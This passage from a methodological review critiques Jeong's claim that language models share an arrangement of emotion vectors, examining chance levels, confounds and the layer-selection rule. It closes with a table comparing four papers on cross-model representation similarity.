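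This method avoids the inflation that would make a Procrustes fit on 21 vectors useless, because the correlation between unrelated arrangements averages zero whatever the hidden dimension. If one model's emotions are randomly relabeled, the correlation has a standard deviation of roughly 0.07, so a correlation of 0.742 is far above chance.

Jeong rightly declines to interpret a standard p-value, because the 210 cosines are not independent: each vector appears in 20 of them. The heading of one figure still gives $p = 7.7\times10^{-51}$, which is invalid for the same reason. Relabeling the emotions in one model many times would give a valid p-value.

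Two models can reach a correlation of this size without agreeing in detail. The list contains 11 negative emotions, such as afraid and guilty, and 10 that are positive or neutral. If, in both models, every cosine between two emotions in the same group were higher than every cosine between emotions in different groups, and the models agreed on nothing else, the rank correlation would be about 0.75. The lowest observed value, 0.742 between Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, could therefore come from the split between negative emotions and the rest alone. The mean of 0.834 suggests somewhat finer agreement. Computing the correlation only over pairs of negative emotions would test this directly.

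The models' vectors also come from the same passages. If the passages about fear happen to be set at night, every model's vector for "afraid" will partly represent night, which raises the agreement between models. The comparison involves no map, but its result still depends on one sample of texts. Computing the two models' vectors from different halves of the passages would remove this effect.

In Jeong's own tests, the vectors depend heavily on the procedure. When they come from stories a model writes instead of passages it reads, their arrangement correlates with the original one at only 0.091 in Mistral 7B and 0.355 in Llama 3.1 8B. The arrangements from two different models that read the same passages are far more similar than those from one model under the two procedures. The shared arrangement therefore describes how models process these passages, and it may not apply to how they express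 emotions.

Jeong selects the layer separately for each model, so the choice does not favor agreement between models. The rule picks the layer with the lowest mean cosine among the 21 centered vectors, on the assumption that the emotions are most separate there, but it mainly finds the layer where the vectors' lengths are most balanced. The mean cannot be lower than $-1/20$ for any 21 vectors, and centered vectors of equal length always have exactly that value. Even if ten emotions pointed in one direction and the other eleven in the opposite direction, making the emotions within each group indistinguishable, the mean would be −0.048, close to the minimum.

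In Jeong's comparison, the base version of Gemma-3 1B correlates at about 0.2 with every other model, including its own instruction-tuned version. The base model's activations for unrelated neutral sentences are almost identical in direction, with a mean cosine of 0.997. Jeong is suitably cautious and considers the comparison unreliable instead of concluding that Gemma represents emotions differently.

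The method can't transfer a direction from one model to another. It can show that "afraid" is closer to "anxious" than to "proud" in both models, but not which direction in the second model corresponds to a given direction in the first. Transfer requires fitting a map on other stimuli and running a steering test in the target model, as Xing and colleagues did. Jeong's result makes transfer more plausible for emotions, but isn't a test of it.

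### The four papers compared

| | Yuan and Su | Wang and colleagues | Wu and Khosla | Jeong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Models share a universal subspace for reasoning | Models share a leading direction for sycophancy | Models agree on overall arrangement, less on close neighbors | Models share an arrangement of emotions |
| Score | Mean CCA, 0.79 to 0.92 | First CCA, 0.938 and 0.974; mean CCA, 0.515 and 0.648 | RSA of about 0.5, with Procrustes and linear maps | Rank correlation of cosines, 0.742 to 0.919 |
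| Stimuli $n$ | 324, from 18 concepts | 6,678 | 750 per condition in most map experiments | 21 emotion vectors |
| Dimension $d$ | 1,600 to 4,096 | 42 to 101 selected units | Not given | 1,152 to 4,096 |
| Components $k$ | 10 | 2 to 22 for activations | No truncation mentioned | None, as there is no fit |
| In-sample or held-out | In-sample | Apparently in-sample | Held-out, with split size not given | No map to test |
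| Score expected from unrelated models | Mean of 0.15 if stimuli are independent, up to about 0.7 if not | First at most 0.11, mean at most 0.05 for activations | 0 | 0 |
| Most useful control | Distances between concept averages | Randomly chosen units | Frozen map on altered sentences, and lists of made-up words | A second way of extracting the vectors |
| What the numbers support | A similar arrangement of these 18 concepts | One direction that predicts the label in both models, and probably weaker shared ones | Moderate agreement on English sentences, lowest when they share a syntactic form | A shared split between negative and other emotions, with some finer agreement, for these passages |
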